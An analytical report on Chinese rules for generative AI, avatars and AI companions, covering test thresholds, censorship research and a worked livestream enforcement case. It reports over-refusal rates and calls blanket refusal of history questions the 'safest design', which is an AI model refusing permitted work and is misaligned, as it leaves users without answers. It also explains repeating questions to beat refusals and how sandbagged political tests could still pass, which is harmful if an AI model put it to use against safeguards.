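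The Measures moved the check to before launch. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public must first undergo a security assessment and register with the CAC. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had done so, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

The Measures don't specify how often a model may get a political question wrong. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set numerical limits in February 2024. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003; SAC/TC260, 2024) told providers to assess themselves against each provision, or hire someone to do it, and to submit the report when they registered. If a company did its own assessment, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the security and legal parts had to sign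 the report.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. The State Administration for Market Regulation published it as *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). Some of the companies that have to pass the test helped to draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. So did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the national computer emergency response centre, whose deputy director later argued publicly for the digital human draft.

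The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies can ignore without breaking the law. But a provider that wants to register has good reason to follow this one, because its introduction describes it as support for registration, testing and evaluation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, published an English translation dated May 2026, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). CSET's editors doubt in it that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely. The translation presents the 2025 text as the final version, and Beijing's draft standard for avatars also cites that edition.

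### The risk list

Both documents have the same list of 31 risks. The first eight appear under the heading "content that violates core socialist values":

1. inciting the subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system;
2. endangering national security and interests, or damaging the national image;
3. inciting secession, or undermining national unity and social stability;
4. advocating terrorism or extremism;
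5. advocating ethnic hatred;
6. advocating violence, obscenity or pornography;
7. spreading false and harmful information;
8. other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit.

The next risks are nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright, and seven violations of other people's rights, such as the right to privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

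The heading over the political items could help a company accused of breaching core socialist values. Under it, content violates those values if it falls under one of the list's eight items, the last of which refers to other law. The company could argue that Article 11 of the draft should have the same limits, although a recommended standard doesn't bind an inspector.

The list also merges the two tiers of Chinese content law. If the avatar says that all people from Henan cheat, the remark is regional discrimination and counts as one failure. A call for Xinjiang to secede also counts as one failure, although the law treats it far more severely.

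It is less clear how a tester should mark the shipping list that treats Taiwan as a country, because item 3 has the same ambiguity about "incite" as the older laws. Under the standard, each company writes its own procedures and criteria for recognising the 31 risks. Whoever writes those criteria therefore has to decide a question that lawmakers left open, and two companies could mark the same answer differently.

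### Filtering the training data

Suppose the company that builds the avatar's language model wants to train it on text from a Chinese web forum. The forum is one source under the standard, which defines a source as a domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset. Staff check a random sample of the forum's text before collecting anything. If more than 5 per cent of the sample contains illegal or undesirable information, they may not use the forum. If the sample passes, they collect the text and check another sample against the same limit.

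They must then filter all the remaining text using keywords, human checks or classifiers (models that sort material into categories). An assessor tests the result by having people check a sample of at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96 per cent must be clean, and having software check a tenth of the data, of which at least 98 per cent must be clean. Each type of data, such as text or video, needs its own samples.

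These limits allow a lot of banned material. In a collection of a billion documents, 2 per cent is 20 million. Most of those might only infringe copyright or privacy, but a model could still learn a separatist slogan from the rest.

Filtering can also remove too much. A separatist's leaflet and a news report about his trial contain many of the same words, and a crude filter would delete both. The model would then be less likely to repeat the leaflet's slogans, but also less able to answer questions about the trial.

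TC260-003 was stricter about sources than the national standard that followed. It barred companies from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, which would exclude much of the foreign press. The national standard dropped this ban and allows foreign data if the company combines it "reasonably" with domestic data, in no specified ratio. The companion standard on training data may be stricter. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft, comes with a note that "safety" in the standard includes censoring criticism of Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China.

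After filtering, the company trains the model on approved behaviour. It must treat safe output as one of the main measures of a good answer. It can fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples that staff have labelled for safety. The labellers must pass an exam on the relevant laws, and a second person must approve every safety label.

### The keyword library

The company also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it must update at least weekly. Each of the eight risks in the core values group needs at least 200 keywords, so the items on subversion, national security and secession together need only 600. Each kind of discrimination needs at least 100. These minimums add up to 2,500, and the company decides how to distribute the other 7,500.

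Staff use keywords to check training data and test answers, and the service can use them to screen what people type or say to the avatar. If someone keeps entering banned material, the provider must suspend the service for that person. TC260-003 set the threshold at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the national standard lets each provider choose a number and publish it.

### Questions to answer and questions to refuse

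The company then writes three banks of test questions and updates them at least monthly.

The largest set of questions, with at least 2,000, tests whether the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks. It must include at least 50 questions on each political risk and each kind of discrimination, and at least 20 on every other risk.

Another bank has at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, with at least 20 for each political item and each kind of discrimination. The standard describes these as questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out banned content. It gives no examples, but "Write a speech calling on Tibetans to declare independence" would presumably qualify.

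The last bank has at least 500 questions that the model must not refuse. They cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history, and heroes and martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. This bank prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse every question about politics. The model has to explain how the National People's Congress works while avoiding the 31 risks, and the easiest way to do both is to repeat the official account.

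The standard makes an exception for models built for one field, which matters for avatars. If a topic is irrelevant to the model's work, the company may leave it out of the test questions the model must answer, but must then add it to the questions the model must refuse. A model used only to sell coats could meet the standard by refusing to discuss Chinese history. This is probably the safest design for a brand, though viewers may find it dull.

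### A model that passes

The table shows what happens when an assessor draws the smallest permitted samples.

| Test | Sample | Required result | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% safe | 100 |
| Safe answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% safe | 100 |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
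| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

The 90 per cent rate applies to all 31 risks together, with no separate rate for the political ones. If a company writes a bank of 2,000 questions with the minimum of 50 each on subversion, national security and secession, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 75 of those 150. A model could fail all 75 and still pass if it made fewer than 25 other mistakes.

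That model would fail the refusal test. A minimum bank of 500 has 60 questions on the three subjects, so a sample of 300 would include about 36, and a model can answer at most 15 of the 300 and still pass. But a model that failed on secession alone would probably pass. It would answer about 12 of the 300 questions it should refuse and give about 25 unsafe answers out of 1,000, both within the limits.

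The example shows only that the published numbers guarantee little about any one subject. No sensible company would try to register such a model, and officials also run their own checks. A Carnegie Endowment report describes audits by specialised CAC teams that focused on politically sensitive questions.

In daily use, most viewers ask about sizes and delivery. If the avatar receives 100,000 questions a day and one in a thousand is a provocation like those in the refusal bank, a model that only just passed would answer about five of those 100. Some of the five answers might be harmless, since replying "Tibet is part of China" also counts as failing to refuse.

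Someone who wants to embarrass the brand can improve their odds by repeating a question. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. If the chance of an answer is 5 per cent each time and the attempts are independent, a person who asks 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). The rule on suspending repeat offenders makes this harder for one person, but it doesn't stop 20 different viewers from asking once each.

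The real service may do better than these figures, because the standard tests the model's raw output. Filters on the viewer's question and the finished answer would stop some failures before the avatar spoke.

Article 4, however, has no pass rate. A provider can meet every threshold in the standard and still break the law if its service generates one separatist sentence. The test result would then be useful mainly as evidence that the provider had taken care.

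### What researchers have measured

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton measured how models handle such questions in practice. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from the United States. The subjects came from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

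| Model | Origin | Refusals in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | China | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | China | 10% |
| Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | United States | 0% to 2.8% |

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when the researchers excluded refusals. About 8 to 22 per cent of their responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the writer who went to prison for inciting subversion, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. That answer contains no incitement and might well pass a safety test, but a viewer who believed it would be worse off than one who got a refusal.

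Over-refusal can affect businesses too. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks bear an inscription praising Mao Zedong. An avatar selling tours of Beijing would lose customers if it refused such questions.

These figures are getting old, since Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023 and three of the four Chinese models date from that year. The researchers also used the models through a programming interface, without the extra controls in consumer apps. When they tried Ernie Bot by hand, some prompts ended the conversation and erased it from the chat history.

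*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports evidence of censorship bias, a less visible effect than refusal, in every model evaluated. Its researchers built a classifier that distinguishes censored from uncensored Chinese writing with 91 per cent accuracy. The classifier can reveal a broad pattern, but it misclassifies about one text in eleven, so it is poor evidence about any single answer.

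### Legal pressure or training data

A Chinese model might avoid a subject because its makers fear the CAC. It might also do so without any decision by its makers, because censors had removed the subject from the Chinese internet before anyone collected the training data.

There is good evidence that Chinese media affect training data. Fortune (2026) describes a study in Nature of Chinese media text in CulturaX, an open collection used to train language models. The study identified more than three million Chinese-language documents there. American companies also train on text from the Chinese internet, so the effect may extend to their models, but Fortune found no proof that Beijing had deliberately manipulated them.

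Pan and Xu tried to separate the explanations by asking the same questions in English. If Chinese-language data caused the refusals, they should mostly disappear in English. All the models refused less often in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. This is fairly strong evidence that the language of the data is not the whole cause.

They also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions and found a considerably smaller gap between Chinese and American models, which makes general technical weakness an unlikely explanation. Missing training data is harder to rule out, because it would also cause trouble mainly on sensitive subjects. They also counted short replies containing "I do not know" as refusals, though these could reflect real ignorance.

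The tested version of ChatGLM came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused far less than the other Chinese models. This suggests that the Measures may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins may explain the difference, as Pan and Xu acknowledge. CEIAS summarises their results as refusal rates of 30 to 60 per cent for Chinese models, which leaves out ChatGLM and so omits the only comparison between models released before and after the Measures took effect.

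Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important cause, but say their study doesn't prove it. They cite more direct evidence from the CAC's own account of a 2025 campaign against AI abuse. The CAC reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that companies including the security firm 360 had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. These companies were changing their systems under official pressure, although the account doesn't show how much their refusal rates changed.

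The national standard also makes the two explanations harder to separate. When a company deletes documents about Tibet to meet the 96 per cent requirement, the model lacks that information because of a gap in its training data, but regulation caused the gap. A better study would compare one company's model before and after registration, with the training data held constant. Only the companies could easily run it, and they have little reason to publish the results.

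### What a text test misses in an avatar

On 3 June 2022, the eve of the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, China's best-known livestream seller at the time, Li Jiaqi, showed viewers an ice cream cake decorated to look like a tank. The stream cut out soon afterwards, which Li blamed on a technical fault. He did not return to livestreaming for more than three months, and the authorities gave no explanation. His words only advertised ice cream, so a test that checked the words alone would have missed the tank.

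An avatar can cause the same kind of trouble even when the language model's text is harmless. The clothing brand's avatar might praise a coat in front of a map that leaves out Taiwan, or hold up a blank sheet of paper, as people did during the protests of November 2022. A sarcastic tone or a smile at the wrong moment could turn a respectful sentence about martyrs into mockery.

The national standard partly deals with this. Its question banks must cover every kind of content the service generates, including images, audio and video, which TC260-003 did not require. If one system generates the whole video of the avatar, the assessor should therefore test the video. But many avatars are assembled from separate parts: the model generates the words, a designer makes the figure, and the brand picks the clothes and backdrop from a menu. The assessor can then test the model thoroughly without seeing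 the figure, clothes or backdrop.

The choices can also change after the test. A provider must assess its model again after an important update, but changing the avatar's jacket doesn't update the model. The provider also can't test every combination. With 50 outfits, 40 backdrops and 30 gestures, a brand could make 60,000 different scenes, not counting what the avatar says.

The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's draft standard for avatars, *Security technical requirements for virtual digital human*, which Beijing's police proposed, covers appearance in more detail. It would require clothing, jewellery and props to avoid racial and sexual discrimination and religiously sensitive elements. Backdrops could not contain "sensitive geographical markers" or political symbols. The draft also applies the national standard's list of risks, except the last two, to the data that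 companies collect to make an avatar.

It has no pass rates, however, and no rule on what gestures may express. Its ban on political symbols is also too broad to apply literally, because it would cover the national flag, which might well appear behind a virtual newsreader in Beijing.

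## The 2026 rules on human-like AI: the same bans in a finished text

On 10 April 2026, a week after publishing the digital human draft, the CAC issued final rules for AI companions jointly with the national planning commission, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. The rules, called the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, took effect on 15 July. They apply to AI, such as a virtual girlfriend, that imitates a person's character, way of thinking and style of conversation to offer the public "sustained emotional interaction".

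The rules on human-like AI are the closest available guide to what the final digital human rules may look like. The CAC was working on both texts that spring, and the human-like AI rules have since been finalized and taken effect.

### The political clause in December and in April

The first draft of the human-like AI rules, dated 27 December 2025, names few political offences. In the full English translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, Article 7 bans content that endangers national security, harms national honour and interests, "undermines ethnic unity", conducts illegal religious activities or spreads rumours that disrupt economic and social order. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) lists the same items. Neither version mentions subversion, the socialist system, secession or the unity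 of the state. "Ethnic unity" is almost certainly a translation of 民族团结 (ethnic solidarity).

Article 8 of the final text names all four. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives Article 8 in full in English. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's translation of all 32 articles, gives it in Japanese.

| Subject | December 2025 draft, Art. 7 | Final text, Art. 8 |
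|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers and users | Providers |
| Forbidden act | Generating or spreading | Generating |
| National security, honour and interests | Yes | Yes |
| Subversion and the socialist system | Not named | Inciting subversion or overthrow |
| Secession and the unity of the state | Not named | Yes |
| Terrorism, extremism, historical nihilism | Not named | Advocating them |
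| Core socialist values | Not named, though Art. 10 requires training data consistent with them | Content that violates them |
| Ethnic relations | Undermining ethnic solidarity | Advocating ethnic hatred or discrimination |
| Antagonism between groups | Not named | Stirring it up |
| Illegal religious activities | Yes | Yes |
| Rumours | If they disrupt economic and social order | Yes, with no such condition |

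The final clause includes the two bans that set the digital human draft apart from the general content lists, on historical nihilism and on breaches of core socialist values. It also lists obscenity, pornography, gambling and violence in the same order as reported for the draft. The CAC probably used one list for both texts. If so, Article 11 of the digital human draft may well include items missing from its published summaries, such as ethnic hatred and harm to the honour of the state. If it does ban ethnic hatred, an avatar's slur against Uyghurs would be illegal content under the draft itself.

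The digital human draft's political clause may not change much before it becomes final, because the big change in wording came between December and April and the draft already uses the newer version.

The translations differ on whether the rules ban undermining national unity itself or only inciting others to undermine it. A Japanese verb comes after its objects, so City-Yuwa's translators had to choose what "incite" covers, and they applied it to both secession and undermining unity. Latham & Watkins' English has "incites separatism or undermines national unity", which reads more like two separate bans. Xinhua prints the Chinese with an enumeration comma, which favours the Japanese reading. On that reading, an AI companion that called Taiwan a country in a geography quiz would not breach this item, though an inspector might read it differently.

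### What the new wording does in law

Naming subversion and secession in the final rules made almost nothing newly illegal. The Cybersecurity Law and the 2023 generative AI rules already banned an AI companion from urging its user to fight for Tibet's independence, for example. The December draft would also have banned this speech, either under "national security" or under its last item, which covered anything else that breaks the law.

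The change does make the ban easier to apply. An official who relies on "endangers national security" has to explain the danger, but a call to join a separatist movement is plainly incitement. The new items also match the political risks in the national standard for generative AI, so a company can reuse the keywords and test questions it already has.

The final wording on ethnic relations is narrower. A call for school lessons in Mongolian, for example, might count as undermining ethnic solidarity but not as advocating hatred. The change was unlikely to have much effect, because the ethnic unity law took effect on 1 July, two weeks before these rules, and Article 8 ends with a ban on other activities that violate laws, which covers violations of the ethnic unity law.

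The items on rumours and group antagonism, by contrast, are stricter than in the digital human draft. A false story about a late flood warning can breach the clause even if it causes no disorder. An AI companion that says everyone from Henan cheats could be stirring up antagonism between groups, which Article 8 bans outright. In the digital human draft, the same remark fits most easily under undesirable content in Article 12.

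#### Users drop out of the clause

The December draft covered "provision and use", so it would have applied to a user who got an AI companion to give a separatist speech and posted the recording. The final clause applies only to generating the content while providing the service. China Daily reported a ban on "generating or spreading", but spreading is no longer in the clause. The user who posts the recording still breaks the general rules on online content.

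The digital human draft kept both verbs. The CAC could still trim the clause in the final version, but the difference looks deliberate, because the CAC published the draft with "spreading" only a week before issuing companion rules without it.

#### Fines, and what they are for

Jia and Long noticed that the December draft set no fines of its own and said they would watch whether the final text did. The final text sets fines in Article 30. Officials first apply any penalty that a law or State Council regulation provides. If there is none, they can issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan only if the breach endangers people's lives or health and causes harm.

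Those ceilings match the limits that a 2021 State Council notice set for fines created by departmental rules. Oddly, under these rules alone, a provider can be fined twice as much for a companion that encourages suicide as for one that calls for revolution. Other laws can punish calls for revolution much more heavily, so the fines in these rules matter most for content that no higher law clearly covers, such as a companion's unorthodox view of the land reform.

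Little in the rest of the text deals specifically with politics. A provider must assess its service's security before launch, again when it reaches a million registered or 100,000 monthly users, and whenever there is a risk to national security or the public interest. But the rules list assessment topics such as training data, users in crisis, minors, elderly people and complaints. Political speech could fall under the general heading of security measures. The generative AI regime still contains the detailed political testing, and Latham & Watkins stress that the new rules supplement that regime and do not replace it.

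Chen Zihan 陈姿含 (2026), in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, describes the rules as a move from governing content to governing relationships between people and machines. She reasons that a conversation can manipulate the user even when every message in it is lawful. This description fits the bans on inducing dependence well, but not the political clause, which a single sentence can breach.

### Where the two sets of rules overlap

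Duan and colleagues suggest that companies classify a product by what it does before looking at any particular regulation. The tests are whether it keeps up an emotional interaction, whether it appears to users as an identifiable figure, and whether it can act in physical space. One product can meet more than one test. *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), an interview with Xin Yanyan of a Fudan University centre on AI governance, similarly separates imitating how people look from imitating their personality.

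| Product | Human-like AI rules | Digital human draft |
|---|---|---|
| Text companion that remembers its user | Yes | No, it has no figure |
| The clothing brand's sales avatar | No, if there is no lasting emotional bond | Yes |
| Companion with a human face and voice | Yes | Yes |
| Virtual idol driven by a live performer | Probably not, as the personality is the performer's | Yes |
| Robot toy that befriends a child | Yes, if the bond is sustained | No, it exists physically |

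#### A companion with no face

The digital human draft doesn't cover a companion that only writes or talks, but Duan and colleagues don't think such a companion is less risky, because people may project their feelings more easily onto something without a definite appearance. The rules on human-like AI also place it under nearly the same political ban as an avatar. If a user wants Xinjiang to secede, and the companion warmly agrees and offers to help write a leaflet, the provider has broken Article 8 of those rules. Habitually agreeing with the user could be a separate breach, because the same article forbids flattering users until they become dependent.

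#### A seller with no emotional bond

Article 2 exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research from the rules, but only where they involve no sustained emotional interaction. The clothing brand's avatar is therefore exempt while it talks about coats, but it may lose the exemption if it consoles a regular viewer about her divorce every evening.

It is hard to say when the avatar would come under the rules. When the December draft came out, Geopolitechs called "emotional interaction" more a description than a defined legal term. The final text added "sustained" and the list of exclusions, which helps, but in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong 董 and Wang 汪 (2026) still find that its definitions need work and recommend a general definition with a list of examples.

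The answer makes little difference for political speech, because the 2023 rules' ban covers any avatar that generates its own replies, even if it offers no emotional support.

#### A companion with a face

Both texts would apply to a virtual boyfriend with a face, a voice and a memory. Both prohibit offering virtual partners to minors. The draft would require the provider to keep the words "digital human" on screen, and the human-like AI rules also require the provider to remind the user of the time after every two hours of continuous use.

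If the virtual boyfriend called for secession in a private chat, the provider would breach both bans by generating the words. Only the digital human draft would also cover spreading them, for example if the provider used the conversation in an advertisement. The human-like AI rules let a provider respond to a major security risk by restricting functions, while the draft would have it suspend or end the service and deregister the figure. If thousands of people had a relationship with the same character, they could all lose it because of what it said to one of them.

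Lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover AI companions run from abroad. Latham & Watkins think the final rules are unlikely to reach foreign providers, because the text lacks the 2023 rules' express provision on them. Jia and Long read similar wording in the December draft, on services offered to the public in China, as broad enough to cover services supplied from abroad. The disagreement would matter, for example, to a Taiwanese company whose companion discussed independence with users in Fujian.

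### Doubao, Qwen and the user-made agents

In February, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan 2026) warned that the December draft could place significant new compliance burdens on companies that make AI companions and chatbots. By July, several large companies had decided to close the features most exposed to the rules.

The features were collections of "agents", characters with their own names, personalities and ways of talking. The companies made some of them, and users made many of the others. Fu 付 and Feng 冯 (2026), in *多平台宣布下线AI对话智能体功能*, found that a Doubao user could give an agent a role and a name, then choose a voice for it or clone their own.

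Tencent closed the agents in its Yuanbao app on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao told users on the evening of 3 July that its agents would go offline on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Alibaba's Qwen made a similar announcement the next morning. *Are we human?* (Wency Chen, 2026) reports that Qwen planned to disable human-like and user-made agents on 10 July and its other agents on 15 July. NetEase Cloud Music closed a companion app, Miaoshi (妙时), on 14 July. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that users protested at losing their chat histories.

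None of these companies is known to have blamed the rules. Doubao cited "product function adjustments", and NetEase's customer service called its closure a normal business adjustment. The dates make these reasons hard to accept as the full explanation. Still, Liu Dingding, an industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), thought the companies also wanted to spend less on products that earned little.

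Qwen went further than the rules required. In *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (Cui 崔, 2026), Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, says that agents for tasks such as customer service or study fall outside the rules, but Qwen closed its other agents anyway. Sorting a large collection of user-made characters into tools and companions would have been expensive, and a character presented as a tutor can become a confidant after a few weeks.

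### Whether political content played a part

No published account links the withdrawals to political content. Sang connected them with agents' long-term memory and fixed roles, which can make users feel that they are talking to a real person. Luo 罗 (2026), in *豆包千问智能体功能7月15日下线 AI拟人化互动新规同日施行*, lists the rules' red lines on self-harm, minors and dependence but omits the political clause, which comes first in Article 8. Fu and Feng cite as background their newspaper's investigation of companion apps with sexualised characters and ineffective youth modes. Yang 杨 (2026), in *豆包、千问双双砍掉智能体功能，7月15日同步下线*, reports without naming a source that officials had briefed AI platforms on checking for minors, emotional inducement and overspending.

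Wency Chen comes closest to a political explanation when she notes that the rules cite "extremist ideas" among the risks, along with privacy leaks, damage to health and addiction. She does not suggest that ByteDance or Alibaba acted for that reason.

A wider clean-up of AI services was also under way. Shanghai's internet regulator announced on 26 June that it had removed more than 14,000 agents. Ma and Zhang mention fake official bodies and vulgar role-play among the violations on such platforms, and say that some of the removed agents promoted sports betting. The CAC's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that the first phase of the national campaign dealt with just over 14,000 AI products of all kinds, so either Shanghai accounts for nearly all of them or the two offices count differently.

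The campaign's stated targets were unregistered models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. Weak filters could include those that miss political content. The CAC praised Alibaba for better keyword blocking and the model developer Zhipu for checking conversations whose intent reverses over several turns. Both techniques would help block political speech, though the CAC didn't mention political speech in its statement.

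Silence is weak evidence here, since Chinese companies seldom discuss political censorship in public. They also had a plausible reason to worry. A user could create a character who is an exiled independence activist and publish it for anyone to talk to, and the platform's model would write the character's lines. Because the clause no longer includes users, the platform alone would be responsible for those lines under Article 8. Dong and Wang want the rules to distinguish direct from indirect providers, which might have let a platform share that responsibility with whoever designed the character.

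The timing, however, suggests that Doubao and Qwen removed their agents because of the rules on dependence and minors. The 2023 rules had already made providers responsible for political content, and both apps ran their agents under those rules until July 2026. They also kept their general chatbots, which can produce a separatist speech as easily as a custom character can. The main change on 15 July was the set of duties for services that create lasting emotional bonds with users, and user-made characters were the part of each app most likely to create such bonds.

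## How the draft would enforce the ban: one livestream followed through

Suppose a cosmetics brand with twelve employees rents an AI sales avatar and streams with it every evening on a large platform. The rental company licenses the avatar's language model from another firm. One evening a viewer types, "Is Taiwan part of China?" The avatar replies that Taiwan is an independent country and that everyone watching should help keep it that way. Nobody at the four companies wrote the reply, but the regulator treats it as incitement to secession.

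In the draft's terms, the brand is the service user, the avatar company is the service provider, and the model firm is the technical supporter. The draft would give each of them, and the platform, duties before, during and after the stream.

### Before the broadcast

The avatar company would do most of the preparation. A livestreaming service meets the test of opinion or mobilisation capacity, so Article 21 would make the company file its algorithm with the CAC. The draft borrows the filing procedure from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Under those rules, a company submits its name, the type and purpose of the algorithm, and a self-assessment, and the CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number. The company can file up to ten working days after launch. If the same deadline applies here, the avatar could sell lipstick for two weeks before the company files.

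The model firm would have to follow the same filing procedure, but Digital Policy Alert mentions a security assessment only for providers. Under the CAC's 2018 rules on these assessments, a company examines how it verifies users' identities, keeps logs and handles illegal content, then reports to the CAC and the police. It must repeat the assessment if the spread of illegal content shows that its safeguards are failing. The avatar company could therefore have to repeat its assessment because of the reply about Taiwan.

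The brand has neither duty if it only rents the avatar and streams on someone else's platform. Huang says a brand in this position can rely to some extent on the platform's licences and account controls. A brand that puts an avatar in its own app has to consider whether it needs to file the algorithm. Either way, he advises brands to check a supplier's filing, its telecommunications licence and the registration of its language model before signing.

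The avatar company must also sign agreements with the brand and the model firm that set out who is responsible for content security. Huang suggests that these agreements cover emergency takedowns, help with retrieving logs, and compensation if the supplier fails in its duties. For this stream, the most important clause covers unscripted answers. The brand would want the avatar company to pay for anything the model makes up, while the avatar company would want the brand either to switch off open questions or to accept the risk. A brand with twelve employees will probably have to sign whatever standard contract it gets.

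These contracts determine who compensates whom but don't bind the CAC. They also give the avatar company a way to control its customers. Liu Xiaochun, the internet law scholar, told Voice of China that providers would have to regulate users' conduct by agreement. For instance, a provider could reserve the right to cut off any brand that tells its avatar to discuss politics.

The last preparation is the system for managing the "direction" of content, which platforms would also need, according to Digital Policy Alert. The published summaries don't explain what it would contain. For a small brand, it might be a page that lists the subjects the avatar may discuss, gives an approved answer on Taiwan and names the employee who can stop the stream.

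### What Beijing's draft standard would check

Beijing's draft standard for avatars describes the checks more concretely. The company would need a review system for the avatar's conversation and software that filters out fake news and illegal or undesirable information, "including but not limited to" political, religious and ethnic content. It would also have to update its list of sensitive words regularly and have an emergency procedure, such as a one-touch shutdown or freeze.

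A word list would be a poor way to block the reply about Taiwan, because "Taiwan" appears in ordinary questions about delivery, and "independent" and "country" are harmless words. The filter has to analyse the whole sentence, and preferably the question before it. The standard does not set an accuracy rate for filters or a time limit for the shutdown.

The standard sets limits on an avatar's clothing and backdrops, and would also require the company to record who opened, changed or exported a background scene, and when. If the avatar had stood in front of a map without Taiwan, this record would show whether a designer at the avatar company or someone else had added the map.

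The standard also requires a hidden mark in the avatar's output that software can still recover after compression, cropping and added noise. Such a mark might survive when a viewer films the screen, unlike the metadata in the national labelling rules, though filming with a phone also distorts the image in other ways.

The standard has separate requirements for avatars in government services, finance, education, social entertainment and medicine, but none for sales. The closest is the entertainment section, which calls for review of the avatar's output and real-name verification of its account. Under China's Standardization Law, local standards are only recommendations, so a company could decline to follow this one, though that would be risky in Beijing because the city's police proposed it.

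### During the broadcast

The avatar company's filters can check both the viewer's question and the model's reply before the speech engine reads the reply aloud. A human reviewer could rarely do the same without leaving the avatar silent for several seconds.

Article 15 requires a combination of technical tools and human review, along with risk monitoring, early warnings and logs. In practice, the software would have to prevent the reply, while a human reviewer limited the damage from any reply that got through. A warning might appear on the reviewer's screen as soon as the conversation turned to Taiwan. The reviewer could then switch the avatar to recorded answers to keep a follow-up question from producing another speech.

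On Huang's reading, the brand would share these duties. It cannot inspect the model, but it can watch its own stream and stop it. The platform has its own duty to review content and deal promptly with illegal material, and since 2016 CAC rules have required livestreaming platforms to be able to cut a stream instantly. The model firm probably sees only text requests and may not know that one came from a live sales show.

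Each company would also hold a different part of the evidence:

- the avatar company has the viewer's question, the instructions given to the model, the reply and the filter's decision;
- the platform has the video, the comments and the number of viewers;
- the brand has its settings and any messages between its staff;
- the model firm knows which version of the model was running.

No summary of the draft specifies how long companies must keep these logs. The Cybersecurity Law requires at least six months for network logs, and the market regulator's rules on online trading require platforms to keep video of sales livestreams for three years. An investigator looking into a livestream a year later might therefore be able to watch the video but not find out why the avatar said what it did, because the logs could already have been deleted.

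### After the broadcast

Once the avatar company finds a user doing something illegal through its service, it must respond. According to Digital Policy Alert, the measures are dynamic identity verification, warnings, restrictions on functions and termination of the service. "Dynamic" verification presumably means checking who is operating the account at that moment, for example with a live face scan. This would help if someone had stolen the brand's password and typed the sentence about Taiwan.

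Checking the account holder's identity or warning the brand does little good when the model composed the sentence by itself. The account holder is who the records say, and a warning will not change the model. Restricting functions would be more useful, because the company could turn off open questions and limit the brand to a scripted avatar.

The company would have to suspend the service and deregister the figure if there were a "significant risk". Secessionist speech to a large audience would probably qualify, though the summaries don't define the term. The company would also have to eliminate the effects, which would at least mean deleting the recordings it controls. It could also mean asking platforms to remove clips viewers had posted, or publishing a correction.

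Deregistering the avatar would not correct the underlying model, which may be at fault. If the avatar company rents out 300 avatars that run on the same model, the other 299 might still give the same answer. The 2023 generative AI rules address this more directly by requiring a provider that finds illegal output to correct the model, for example by further training, and to report to the authorities. The avatar company would need the model firm's help to correct the model, which is another reason to cover such help in their contract.

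The platform would probably act first. It can end the stream within seconds, and it can restrict or close the brand's account without waiting for the avatar company. According to Xinhua, under the July revision of the general internet rules, the authorities could also have an offender's account functions limited and bar the offender from registering new accounts. Either measure would badly hurt a brand that sells mainly through livestreams.

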